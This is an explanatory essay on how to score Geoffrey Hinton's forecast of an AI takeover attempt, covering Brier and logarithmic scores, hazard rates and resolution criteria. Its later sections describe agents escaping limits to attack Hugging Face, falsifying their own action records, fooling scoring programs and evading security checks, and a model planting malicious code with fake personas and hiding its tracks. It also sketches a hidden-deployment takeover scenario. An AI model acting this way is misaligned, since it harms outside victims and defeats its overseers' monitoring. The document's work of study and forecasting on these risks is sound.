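# How to make a takeover forecast with a wide time window checkable

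## The forecast to be checked and the basic tools

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of deep learning, the technique behind current artificial intelligence (AI). He left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI. In May 2024 he told the BBC programme Newsnight, "My guess is in between five and 20 years from now there's a probability ..." The technology site TechSpot printed the sentence in full.

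Forecasts like this one are hard to check. The window, the span of dates within which the event may happen, runs from May 2029 to May 2044. The event could be a takeover attempt, in which an AI system acts to gain or keep power against the will of the people responsible for it. Such an attempt might fail within minutes. The event could also be a takeover, which is an attempt that succeeds. After a takeover, people can no longer regain control, and perhaps nobody is left to check the forecast.

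Journalists changed the predicted event almost at once. The Asia Business Daily, in *'AI Daebu' Hinton*, reported that the same interview gave a 50% chance that AI would dominate human society within 5 to 20 years. TechSpot added that the scenario would lead to an extinction-level event. A takeover attempt that engineers stopped the same afternoon would arguably fit Hinton's own words, but neither of these reports.

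### The exchange between Huang and Hinton

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, attacked Hinton's record as a forecaster on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." Klein had asked him about Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, which is a different figure from the Newsnight one. Huang replied that the number was "not grounded on science". As an example of a failed prediction, he cited Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists, according to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026).

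Hinton had already conceded part of this. In August he told CNN that such estimates were a "wild guess", because there is too little evidence to calculate precise probabilities (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). In October he replied to Huang in the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He compared it to a bus that you would not board if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing.

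Huang made two complaints that need different evidence. Calling a number "not grounded on science" criticizes how it was produced, while calling a prediction "wrong" criticizes its accuracy. A forecast can be scored for accuracy however it was produced. For example, a weather forecast can be compared with the actual weather whether it came from a computer model or a wild guess. But a forecast about the coming decades can't be scored yet because it has no outcome. Radiology gives Huang better evidence because anyone can check whether hospitals still need radiologists, though it is only one case and very different from takeover.

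The bus comparison in Hinton's reply works only if 10% is roughly right, since a passenger who learned that the true figure was one in ten million would board the bus. So anyone who offers the number as a reason to act is relying on it being roughly right, even if they would rather not call it a prediction. We could check such a figure for buses by taking all those that somebody gave a 10% chance of crashing and counting how many crashed. We can't do the same for AI takeover because we have no comparable set of cases to count.

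Reports of the exchange disagree on what the 10 to 20% refers to. Constantin says it is the chance that AI wipes out humanity, Scribner says it is the chance of societal collapse, and Dina reports that Klein asked about societal destruction. Societies have collapsed before without humanity dying out, so the difference could decide who was right.

### What a checkable forecast needs

A forecast is checkable if two people who disagree about AI could still agree afterwards on how accurate the forecast was. To do so, they need an event that anyone could recognise, dates, a probability, a stated condition, and a scoring method that both accept before the outcome is known. Forecasters write the event and the dates into resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether and when the event happened. Resolving a forecast means applying those rules and declaring the result.

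The condition is whatever must be true for the forecast to apply. Hinton presumably assumes that somebody will have built AI capable of trying to take over. If nobody has by 2044, a forecast that states this condition is void, meaning the scorer cancels it without scoring it. If the forecast doesn't state the condition, it is still scored, and the twenty years without a takeover count against him.

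Huang has also made a dated forecast. A few days before the podcast appeared, Revell (2026) quoted him in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* as giving a "0% chance" that AI will end the world by 2030. This is in some ways more definite than either of Hinton's two statements.

| Statement | Event | Dates | Probability | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2024 | People have to confront AI trying to take over | May 2029 to May 2044 | 50% | What counts as "trying", and as having to confront it |
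| Hinton, as reported in 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | The coming decades | 10 to 20% | When the period ends; which figure in the range to score |
| Huang, September 2026 | AI ends the world | By 2030 | 0% | Whether 2030 itself is included; what short of extinction would count |

None of the three has a condition or a score. The Newsnight sentence has firm dates and a single probability, so it mainly needs fixes to the event and the condition.

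The forecast also needs a rival, because a score means little without another to compare it with. Suppose a sceptic gives 5% to the same event in the same window. If Hinton and the sceptic could agree on criteria, a condition and a score, they would disagree only about the probability, which Hinton puts at 50% and the sceptic at 5%.

### A forecast of rain

The tools for comparing two such numbers come largely from meteorology. A forecaster might give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. This forecast is easy to resolve by counting the day as rainy if the airport gauge collects at least 0.2 millimetres between one midnight and the next. If her forecasts are good, three in ten of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain will be dry. One dry day is therefore weak evidence about her skill, just as one outcome will be weak evidence about a forecast of 50%.

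Many days of forecasts provide more evidence than one. A forecaster is well calibrated if her probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain, and on about 20% of the days to which she gave 20%. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so we can assess Hinton's calibration if he has made enough numerical forecasts, but not the calibration of his single sentence.

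A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. Suppose it rains in a town on 40 days out of 100. Someone who forecasts a 40% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 70% on half of the days, of which 35 are wet, and 10% on the other half, of which 5 are wet. She is also perfectly calibrated, and her forecasts are far more useful. Telling the two forecasters apart requires a scoring rule, which is a formula that turns each forecast and its outcome into a number.

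The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better. In the town above, the forecaster who always says 40% averages 0.24, and the one who separates wet days from dry ones averages 0.15.

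The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For the same 70% forecast, it is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 after rain and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 after a dry day. Lower is again better, but this is a convention. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats higher scores as better, so anyone who compares published scores has to check the sign first.

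The next table applies both rules to four possible forecasts. The two columns of averages are for the case where it actually rains on 70% of such days.

| Forecast of rain | Brier, rain | Brier, dry | Brier, average | Log, rain | Log, dry | Log, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
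| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

On any single wet day the forecaster would have done better to say 100%. On average she does best with 70%, which is what she believes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier, in 1950, with the first attempt to find a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and two lines of algebra show that he succeeded. Let p be the probability that the forecaster believes and x the probability that she reports. Before the outcome is known, the Brier score she expects is

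p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

= p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

Her report appears only in (x − p)², which is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise. If her belief is 70%, reporting either 90% or 50% adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the score she expects, so those two rows of the table have the same Brier average.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper.

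Many natural-looking rules are not proper, such as scoring the absolute difference between forecast and outcome without squaring it. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports it expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but she can lower this to 0.30 by reporting 100%. Under this rule, anyone whose belief is above 50% does best to report 100%, and anyone whose belief is below 50%, like the sceptic who believes 5%, does best to report 0%. Someone who believes exactly 50% expects a score of 0.5 whatever they report, so the rule gives them no reason to prefer the honest forecast to any other.

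Everyday talk of right and wrong predictions corresponds to another rule, the zero–one score. A forecast scores 0 if it was on the correct side of 50% and 1 if it was not. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes this rule as proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs, but forecasts of 51% and 99% always get the same score. If humanity survives the coming decades, a 10 to 20% forecast of extinction will count as right by this rule, the reverse of Huang's verdict. A forecast of exactly 50% has no score unless somebody adds a convention for ties.

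### Choosing the score beforehand

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. A forecaster who was certain and wrong receives an infinite logarithmic score, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes, but a Brier score of only 1. If an event happens, forecasts of 0% and 1% receive Brier scores of 1 and 0.98, but logarithmic scores of infinity and 4.6. If the event does not happen, the 0% forecast's logarithmic score is better by only about 0.01. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 0%, like Huang's for 2030, therefore risks an unlimited penalty for almost no gain.

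Logarithmic scores also add up conveniently across forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of three days, and it rains on only the first two. If the days are independent, the probability she gave to that exact sequence is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. Minus the logarithm of 0.147 is 1.92, which is the sum of her three daily scores. Ranking forecasters by total logarithmic score therefore ranks them by the probability each gave to the whole record.

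Public forecasting competitions do not all use the same scoring rule. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the website Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The choice can change who wins. If it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who always says 88% averages 0.242 on the Brier score, while one who always says 50% averages 0.250. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster wins. On the logarithmic score she loses, averaging 0.73 against 0.69. More days would not help, since Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Anyone who chose the rule after seeing the results could choose the winner, so Hinton and the sceptic would have to agree on a rule before the window opens.

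## Working out what was forecast

A scoring rule needs a probability for each possible outcome, but Hinton's sentence gives only one probability and two dates. To score it, we have to turn it into a probability distribution over dates, which divides the probability between earlier years, later years and never. At least four distributions fit his words:

- **Reading (a).** The event has a 50% chance of happening inside the window and no chance of happening before it.
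- **Reading (b).** The event has a 50% chance of happening inside the window, plus some chance of happening earlier that Hinton did not state.
- **Reading (c).** The window is a central 50% interval, a common way to describe an uncertain date. The event has a 25% chance of coming before the interval and a 25% chance of coming after it or never.
- **Reading (d).** The event has a 50% chance of happening by year 20 in total, including the years before the window opens.

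In the table, q stands for the unstated probability that the event happens before May 2029.

| Reading | Before May 2029 | May 2029 to May 2044 | Later or never | Would an event in 2028 embarrass Hinton? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 50% inside, nothing before | 0% | 50% | 50% | Yes, badly |
| (b) 50% inside, something before | q | 50% | 50% − q | Only if q is small |
| (c) Central interval | 25% | 50% | 25% | No |
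| (d) 50% by year 20 | q | 50% − q | 50% | No |

Suppose an AI system tries to take over in 2028. Under reading (a), Hinton gave this a probability of zero, so his logarithmic score is infinite. Under reading (d), he looks right, since the event happened within 20 years.

In July 2026, almost three years before the forecast window opens, AI agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that the Guardian presented Hinton's October remarks in the context of this attack. The forecast may already need a ruling on whether the attack counts as a takeover attempt.

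If nothing happens before May 2029, the readings also give different chances of an event inside the window. Under (a), the chance is still 50%. Under (c), outcomes with a combined probability of 25% have been ruled out, so the chance rises to 50/75, or 67%. If q is 10%, the chance is 50/90, or 56%, under (b) and 40/90, or 44%, under (d).

Hinton's words fit (b) most literally, because they assign a probability of one half to the window and leave out the years before it. His other interviews support different readings. In December 2023, The Asia Business Daily's *[AI New Year Interview] Geoffrey Hinton* gave his window as "in as little as 5 years, or at most 20 years", which suggests (a). In June 2024, BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* quoted him as giving even odds for "the next 20 years", with no lower limit, which matches the wording of (d).

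Hinton could settle this by giving two more numbers, his probability for the years before May 2029 and his total for the years up to May 2044. Until he does, (a) is the easiest reading to work with because it leaves no number unstated.

### One number for several events

In both of those interviews, Hinton gave a 50% chance of a different event, that AI would become more intelligent than people. The Asia Business Daily then quoted a separate 50% chance that such an AI would seize control. So five months before the Newsnight sentence, Hinton had already given the same odds ("half") and the same window ("five to 20 years") for AI surpassing human intelligence.

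Benzinga's *Terminator In Real Life?* quotes a June 2024 Globe and Mail interview in which Hinton estimated "somewhere between five and twenty years" and gave a 50-50 chance that AI would get smarter than people. He said he did not know the probability that it would then take over, though it seemed to him "quite likely". Benzinga's headline nevertheless gave 5 to 20 years as the time frame for a human "wipe out".

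In April 2025 Hinton gave a lower number for takeover itself, telling CBS that there is "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over" (Nolan, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). He called this a wild guess and gave no deadline. PPC Land's *ai pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* reports that in the same interview he gave a window of 4 to 19 years for superintelligent AI to arrive, with a "good chance" of 10 years or less.

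Four months later, Hinton spoke in Las Vegas about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across cognitive tasks. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that he called five to 20 years a "reasonable bet" for reaching it. MacDailyNews' *‘Godfather of AI’ warns artificial general intelligence may arrive years sooner* (2025), which quotes Forbes on the talk, reports that he attributed the same range to "most experts". A scorer would need to know whether the range was Hinton's own forecast, since he is answerable only for those.

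In September 2026 Hinton was back on Newsnight, where he was asked about another researcher's claim that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quotes his answer: "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me." He added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. The article's summary changed this to "over a 10% probability". That difference is small, but Hinton was also accepting someone else's figure, which is weaker evidence of his belief than a figure he volunteered.

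The table converts each window into calendar dates.

| Hinton's statement | Event | Probability | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | AI surpasses human intelligence | 50% | December 2028 to December 2043 |
| December 2023 | AI that has surpassed people seizes control | 50% | None |
| May 2024 | People have to confront AI trying to take over | 50% | May 2029 to May 2044 |
| June 2024, Globe and Mail | AI gets smarter than people | 50% | June 2029 to June 2044 |
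| June 2024, BNN Bloomberg | AI gets more intelligent than people | 50% | By June 2044 |
| April 2025 | AI takes over | 10 to 20% | None |
| April 2025 | Superintelligent AI arrives | None | April 2029 to April 2044 |
| August 2025 | AGI arrives | "Reasonable bet" | August 2030 to August 2045 |
| September 2026 | AI kills everyone | About 10% | By September 2036 |

### Are the statements consistent?

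If only an AI smarter than people would try to take over, an attempt by 2044 can't be more probable than the existence of such an AI by then. Hinton gave both a 50% chance in the spring and summer of 2024. On that assumption, the two figures are consistent only if a smarter AI is certain to try, and to do so quickly enough that even one built early in 2044 makes its attempt by May. Hinton may think that less capable systems might also try, and he may have been using "half" loosely.

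The figures for takeover conflict more clearly. Multiplying the two numbers from December 2023 gives a 25% chance that AI surpasses people within the window and then seizes control at some point. The chance of a takeover at any time, by any route, must be at least that high, but in April 2025 Hinton put it at 10 to 20%.

The gap is wider than it looks, because his expectation of superintelligent AI had not fallen. If "a good chance" of it within 10 years means at least 50%, then a 20% chance of takeover implies at most a 40% chance that such an AI, once built, takes control. If its arrival is nearly certain, that chance is 10 to 20%. He had said 50% in December 2023 and "quite likely" in June 2024. Either he had become more optimistic about controlling such systems or the numbers were never precise enough to compare.

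Hinton's Newsnight forecast gave a 50% chance of an attempted takeover, and his 2025 figure was a 10 to 20% chance of a successful one. Both can be right if most attempts fail. Some news reports created a contradiction by misreading the 50% as the chance of losing control.

The Spectator Australia quotes Hinton on where a figure of 50% might come from. Loosely paraphrasing the philosopher Blaise Pascal, he says that someone with two alternatives and "very little understanding of what is going on" should say 50%. Philosophers call this kind of rule the principle of indifference, and its answer depends on how we list the alternatives. "AI takes over" and "AI does not take over" get 50% each. But if we split the odds evenly on whether AI will surpass people, and then on whether it will take control, takeover gets 25%. If we list "before 2029", "2029 to 2044", "after 2044" and "never", takeover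 between 2029 and 2044 gets 25%.

The rule also assigns 50% whatever the window, so an attempt between years 5 and 6 would get the same probability as one between years 5 and 20. If Hinton's 50% came from this rule, we can infer little from his window about when he expects an attempt, and the distribution we build from his sentence is more precise than his belief.

### What quiet years do to the forecast

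To follow the forecast through the window, we need to know how Hinton's 50% divides among the fifteen years. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the rate at which we should expect an event at a given moment if it has not happened yet. Call it λ. Under reading (a) it is zero until year 5, and the probability that nothing has happened by a later year t is e^(−λ(t − 5)). This has to equal one half at year 20, so

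e^(−15λ) = 1/2

λ = ln 2 / 15 = 0.046 a year

If no attempt has happened yet, the chance of one in any given year is 1 − e^(−0.046), or about 4.5%. Dividing 50% by 15 gives 3.3%, which is too low if the chance is the same every year. Each year's chance applies only if there was no attempt in earlier years, so fifteen years at 3.3% each give only a 40% chance of an attempt.

Now suppose that May 2034, year 10, arrives without an attempt. The forecast gave a 79% chance of getting this far and a 50% chance of getting to year 20 without one. The remaining 29 percentage points are the chance of an attempt in the last ten years of the window. As a share of the 79%, this is 37%. In general, the probability left at year t is

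1 − 2^(−(20 − t)/15)

The forecaster could instead spread the 50% evenly, at 3.3 percentage points a year. By year 10 the forecaster has used 16.7 points and has 33.3 left. The chance of reaching year 10 without an attempt was 83.3%, so the probability of an attempt in the rest of the window is then 33.3/83.3, or 40%. The sceptic's 5% also shrinks as years pass without an attempt. At a constant hazard rate, it is about 0.34% a year.

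| No attempt by | Hinton, constant hazard rate | Hinton, even spread | The sceptic, constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 (May 2029) | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Year 10 (May 2034) | 37% | 40% | 3.4% |
| Year 15 (May 2039) | 21% | 25% | 1.7% |
| Year 19 (May 2043) | 4.5% | 6.3% | 0.3% |

The even spread gives slightly higher figures because it implies a rising hazard rate. The chance of a takeover in a given year, if none has happened yet, rises from 3.3% in the first year to 6.3% in the last, because the same 3.3 points are divided by a shrinking probability that none has happened. The two columns never differ by more than about four points, so the choice between them hardly matters.

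More extreme shapes would matter. If AI grows more capable every year, the danger might lie mostly near the end of the window. In the extreme case, a forecaster could put the whole 50% in the final year and still say 50% in May 2043, after fourteen years without an attempt. Unless he had announced this in advance, nobody could tell it from a refusal to update. Giving one more number, such as the chance of an attempt by May 2034, would do much to prevent this confusion. A constant hazard rate implies 21% by that date, and an even spread implies 17%. Someone who expects the danger to come late would give a much lower number.

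All these figures assume that the forecaster learns nothing except that no attempt has happened. But he also sees how fast AI improves, and good evidence of danger could raise his probability even in a year without an attempt. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of the second Newsnight interview, Hinton said that his window for a catastrophe had shrunk from 30–50 years to 10–20, and now to perhaps 10 or less, but he did not explain the change. If a forecaster records the reason for a revision, others can check later whether the evidence held up.

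The hazard rate can also be used to compare the two Newsnight interviews. Under reading (a), the 2024 forecast gives a 29% chance of a takeover attempt between May 2029 and September 2036, when the ten-year period in the 2026 interview ends. If AI could kill everyone only as part of such an attempt, a 10% chance of extinction by that date would mean that about a third of those attempts end in extinction before the period closes. The two numbers are therefore compatible.

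### Repeating the forecast every year

Suppose a forecaster says "50% in five to 20 years" every May. In May 2024 this means 2029 to 2044, and in May 2029 it means 2034 to 2049. Under reading (a), the 2029 forecast gives no chance to an attempt in the next five years, whereas the 2024 forecast gave those years 21%. The forecaster has withdrawn that 21% on the day the first window opens, without appearing to change his mind.

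Repeating the same forecast can be honest. Reading (d) gives a 50% chance within 20 years. If the hazard rate is constant from the start, at about 3.5% a year, then after each year without a takeover, the chance for the next 20 years is still 50%. A radioactive atom with a half-life of 20 years behaves the same way, however old it is.

The argument does not carry over to a window that starts in five years. Let s be the chance of no event in five years under a constant hazard rate. The chance of no event in 20 years is then s⁴, and the chance that the first event falls between years 5 and 20 is s − s⁴. This is at most 47%, when s is 0.63, so a forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate cannot justify repeating the sentence exactly. He could come close by rounding 47% up to a half, but he would also have to accept a 37% chance of an attempt in the next five years, which few listeners would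 infer from "between five and 20 years".

Hinton has repeated the range, though not every year and mostly for AI that surpasses people. He gave five to 20 years in December 2023, June 2024 and August 2025, which moved the end of the window from December 2043 to August 2045. In a CBS interview in April 2025, he instead gave 4 to 19 years. PPC Land presents this as an acceleration, but it is also what remains of "five to 20 years" after one year, and it ends at almost the same date as his 2024 forecasts. The later return to five to 20 may just be rounding. In September 2026 he moved the dates closer, so he has not simply kept the danger a fixed number of years away.

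Dated records make such movements visible. Each entry needs the speaker, the day of the statement, the exact words, the event, the probability and the window in calendar dates. Each new statement gets its own entry, and the old entry stays so that it can be scored. If our imaginary forecaster keeps repeating himself until May 2044 and no attempt occurs, the record will hold 21 forecasts, but only the first window will have closed. By May 2054, with still no attempt, eleven windows will have closed. Those eleven misses would be much weaker evidence than eleven separate failures, because the windows overlap and together cover only 25 years.

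Memory is a poor substitute for such a record. In the Chinese account of the 2026 interview, Hinton recalls having given a window of 10 to 20 years, but in interviews from 2023 to 2025 he mostly gave five to 20. He may have been thinking of a different event or another conversation.

Readers can get even the date of a statement wrong. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Godfather of AI’ on AI “exceeding human intelligence* includes a description of the first Newsnight interview that calls Hinton a recent Nobel laureate, but Faisal Islam interviewed him in May 2024 and the prize came that October. A reader who dated the interview to October would start the forecast's window five months late.

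Readers can also credit a forecast to the wrong person. In November 2026 Hinton shared a stage in Toronto with Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. Under a headline about the "Hinton Lectures" and a "three-year alarm bell", *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that one of them saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". That forecast was Christiano's. His three years end in November 2029, six months after Hinton's window opens, and he gave no number for "high risk".

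## Writing resolution criteria for a takeover attempt

Hinton's sentence doesn't define "trying to take over". One reader might count any case of an AI agent breaking into a computer, while the sceptic might count nothing less than an AI system seizing an army. The resolution criteria have to settle such cases in advance.

### A ladder of events

The table separates four events that news reports often describe as one. The operators are the people or companies responsible for running the AI system. The panel is three judges whom the forecasters choose in advance.

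| Event | Threshold | Evidence | Who decides | Date | In a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised act | An AI system does something to a real computer or person that its operators had not allowed | A public statement by the operators or the victim | Whoever keeps the forecast record | Day of the act | The panel rules |
| Takeover attempt | An AI system seeks control that nobody gave it, resists losing it, and carries on after a setback | Records that the system could not alter, and an independent investigation | The panel | Day people first act against it | Majority vote, with one reopening if new records appear |
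| Temporary loss of control | During an attempt, people try to stop the system and fail for at least 24 hours | The same, plus a log of the failed efforts | The panel | Day of the first failed effort | The same |
| Takeover | The loss of control has lasted a year and nobody has a working means of ending it | Whatever survives | The panel, if it can still meet | Day people lost control | Possibly no remedy |

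Each event includes the ones above it, so it can't be more probable than they are.

An unauthorised act is a takeover attempt only if it also involves resistance, meaning steps to stop people from taking back control or from shutting down, correcting or replacing an AI system. For example, the system might copy itself to computers that its operators can't reach, or disable the software that monitors it. Most unauthorised acts are not takeover attempts. An AI agent that spends money without permission has broken a rule, but its operators can still switch it off.

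An attempt counts as sustained only if the system carries on after at least one of its steps has failed, which excludes a single malfunction. A minimum duration would be a poor test because AI agents can do a great deal in an hour, and an attempt that engineers stopped the same afternoon should count.

Duration matters for a loss of control. The 24 hours start when people first try to stop the system and fail. An agent that runs unnoticed for a week shows that the monitoring is bad, but it might still stop as soon as somebody tells it to.

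Nobody can confirm that a loss of control is permanent, because people might regain control later. The one-year limit is a convention that gives the panel something to check.

### Why "having to confront" helps

To confront a takeover attempt, people have to notice it and respond. Their response leaves evidence, such as cancelled passwords, disconnected servers and letters to victims. If the response works, they are still around to describe what happened.

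A completed takeover might leave no witnesses, or any witnesses might see only the records that the AI system lets them see. It might also happen without any confrontation. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, describes one such takeover in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). In her scenario, agents set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company, draw newer models into it and weaken the company's monitoring. The agents gain control of the company as it hands over more of its work, and by then governments and armies may depend on the company's systems.

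The resolution criteria should count any takeover as an attempt, whether or not anyone fought it. If they required a confrontation, an unopposed takeover would resolve the forecast as "no attempt".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software, and many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

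The break-in was clearly unauthorised. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The break-in also had two of the three features of a takeover attempt, since the agents took control of servers nobody had given them and kept going after setbacks.

Resistance is harder to judge. The agents evaded automated security checks, and in about 7% of the transcripts an agent falsified the record of its own actions. But the falsifications the investigators found were small tests, meant to fool the program the agents thought would mark their work. The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

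On this evidence, the break-in falls somewhat short of a takeover attempt. It was not a temporary loss of control either, because the investigators don't report that the agents defied an order to stop. But the investigators could examine events only up to 13 July, and OpenAI has said that agents compromised more of its own infrastructure over the following days. If agents used that access to keep themselves running or to keep their monitors from seeing what they did, this classification would change.

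Cotra found the incident far more severe than she had expected and wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In her account, another jump of this size could motivate agents to maintain a hidden deployment inside the company, which would clearly be resistance. So she and the sceptic could agree that the incident did not meet these criteria and still disagree completely about how worried to be.

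### The UK test incident

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem after it asked agents to attack a simulated network and deliberately left them connected to the internet. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten involved Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model went beyond the test's limits in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

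This too was an unauthorised act, but it was further from a takeover attempt than the break-in at Hugging Face. When an outsider who could reject the agent's code challenged it in public, the agent deceptively edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. No agent tried to break out of AISI's test environment or attack AISI's systems, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert.

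### Motive and belief

Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly. Around 60 mainly wanted to understand the scoring program. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

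An AI system that is pursuing a test score can also be attempting a takeover, for example if it seizes a country's power grid in order to score well.

Criminal law deals with this problem by separating intent from motive. A court can convict a burglar who intended to take jewels without knowing whether he wanted the money for gambling or for his daughter's operation. The panel should likewise ask what each step was meant to achieve, such as preventing a shutdown, and ignore the reason behind that aim. Under this rule, the 66 agents that aimed to get infrastructure or credentials were seeking control, whatever they planned to do with it. Fooling a scoring program is not resistance, because the program only marks the work and can't switch anything off.

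The system's beliefs raise a different problem. Mythos 5 stated that the people it was targeting were simulated. To find out how much this mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). Long-running agents work from summaries of their earlier actions, and the researchers added evidence to such a summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

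The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. Models used these arguments only to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they consider this hard to establish.

An exemption for AI systems that believe they are in a simulation would therefore rest on very unreliable statements. It might also exempt some models almost all the time. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, stated in 89% of simulated test runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. It was right in those runs, but if a model made the same statement everywhere, the rule would never count its actions as a takeover attempt. It is simpler to count what happens to real computers and people, whatever the system believed, and to exclude anything that happens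 entirely inside a simulation.

The criteria also have to exclude attempts that a person ordered. If a general tells an AI system to seize the government, the general is the one trying to take over. The attempt becomes the system's own if the system continues after the general tells it to stop.

### Evidence, judges and dates

An AI developer usually knows the most about an incident involving its models, but it also has a lot to lose. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. A panel that relied on the first explanation could easily have missed the question of a takeover attempt. The panel should therefore wait some months before ruling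 and be able to reopen a case once.

Outside investigators help, but OpenAI set the dates and agreed to the seven questions that Wijk and colleagues could examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. They state that the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that nobody should call such a report independent, and wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access that the US agency investigating air crashes has. The criteria can't create that access, but they can specify an investigator whose conclusions the developer cannot change. If the developer refuses, the panel should decide on the remaining evidence, since otherwise the developer could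 guarantee a ruling of "no attempt" by withholding evidence.

The forecasting site Metaculus (2023) refers disputes over its question on "weakly general" AI to the question's author and two AI experts whom the author picks in good faith. This works when everybody trusts the author, but neither Hinton nor the sceptic would want the other to choose two of the three judges. A vague group of judges is no better. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required that "industry experts" agree with the result, and one bettor objected that such experts are biased. Hinton and the sceptic could borrow a method from commercial arbitration, in which each side names one judge and those two choose the third.

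The criteria also need a rule for dating an attempt. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how one of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January 2026. Anthropic discovered this in August and published the case in September. If a similar delay occurred around May 2029, an attempt might fall inside or outside the window depending on which of these dates the panel used. Metaculus uses the date of the first public description for its question on weakly general AI. Hinton's forecast is about confronting an attempt, so the best date is the day people first acted against it.

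### How criteria age

The criteria for Hinton's forecast have to stay usable until 2044. Metaculus's questions about general AI show how much can go wrong with criteria in just a few years.

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, required a single AI system to pass four tests:

- a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the standard needed for the Loebner Prize's silver award
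- a set of puzzles called Winograd schemas, which ask what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, with a score of at least 90%
- the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with a score at the 75th percentile
- the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which it had to learn within 100 hours of play

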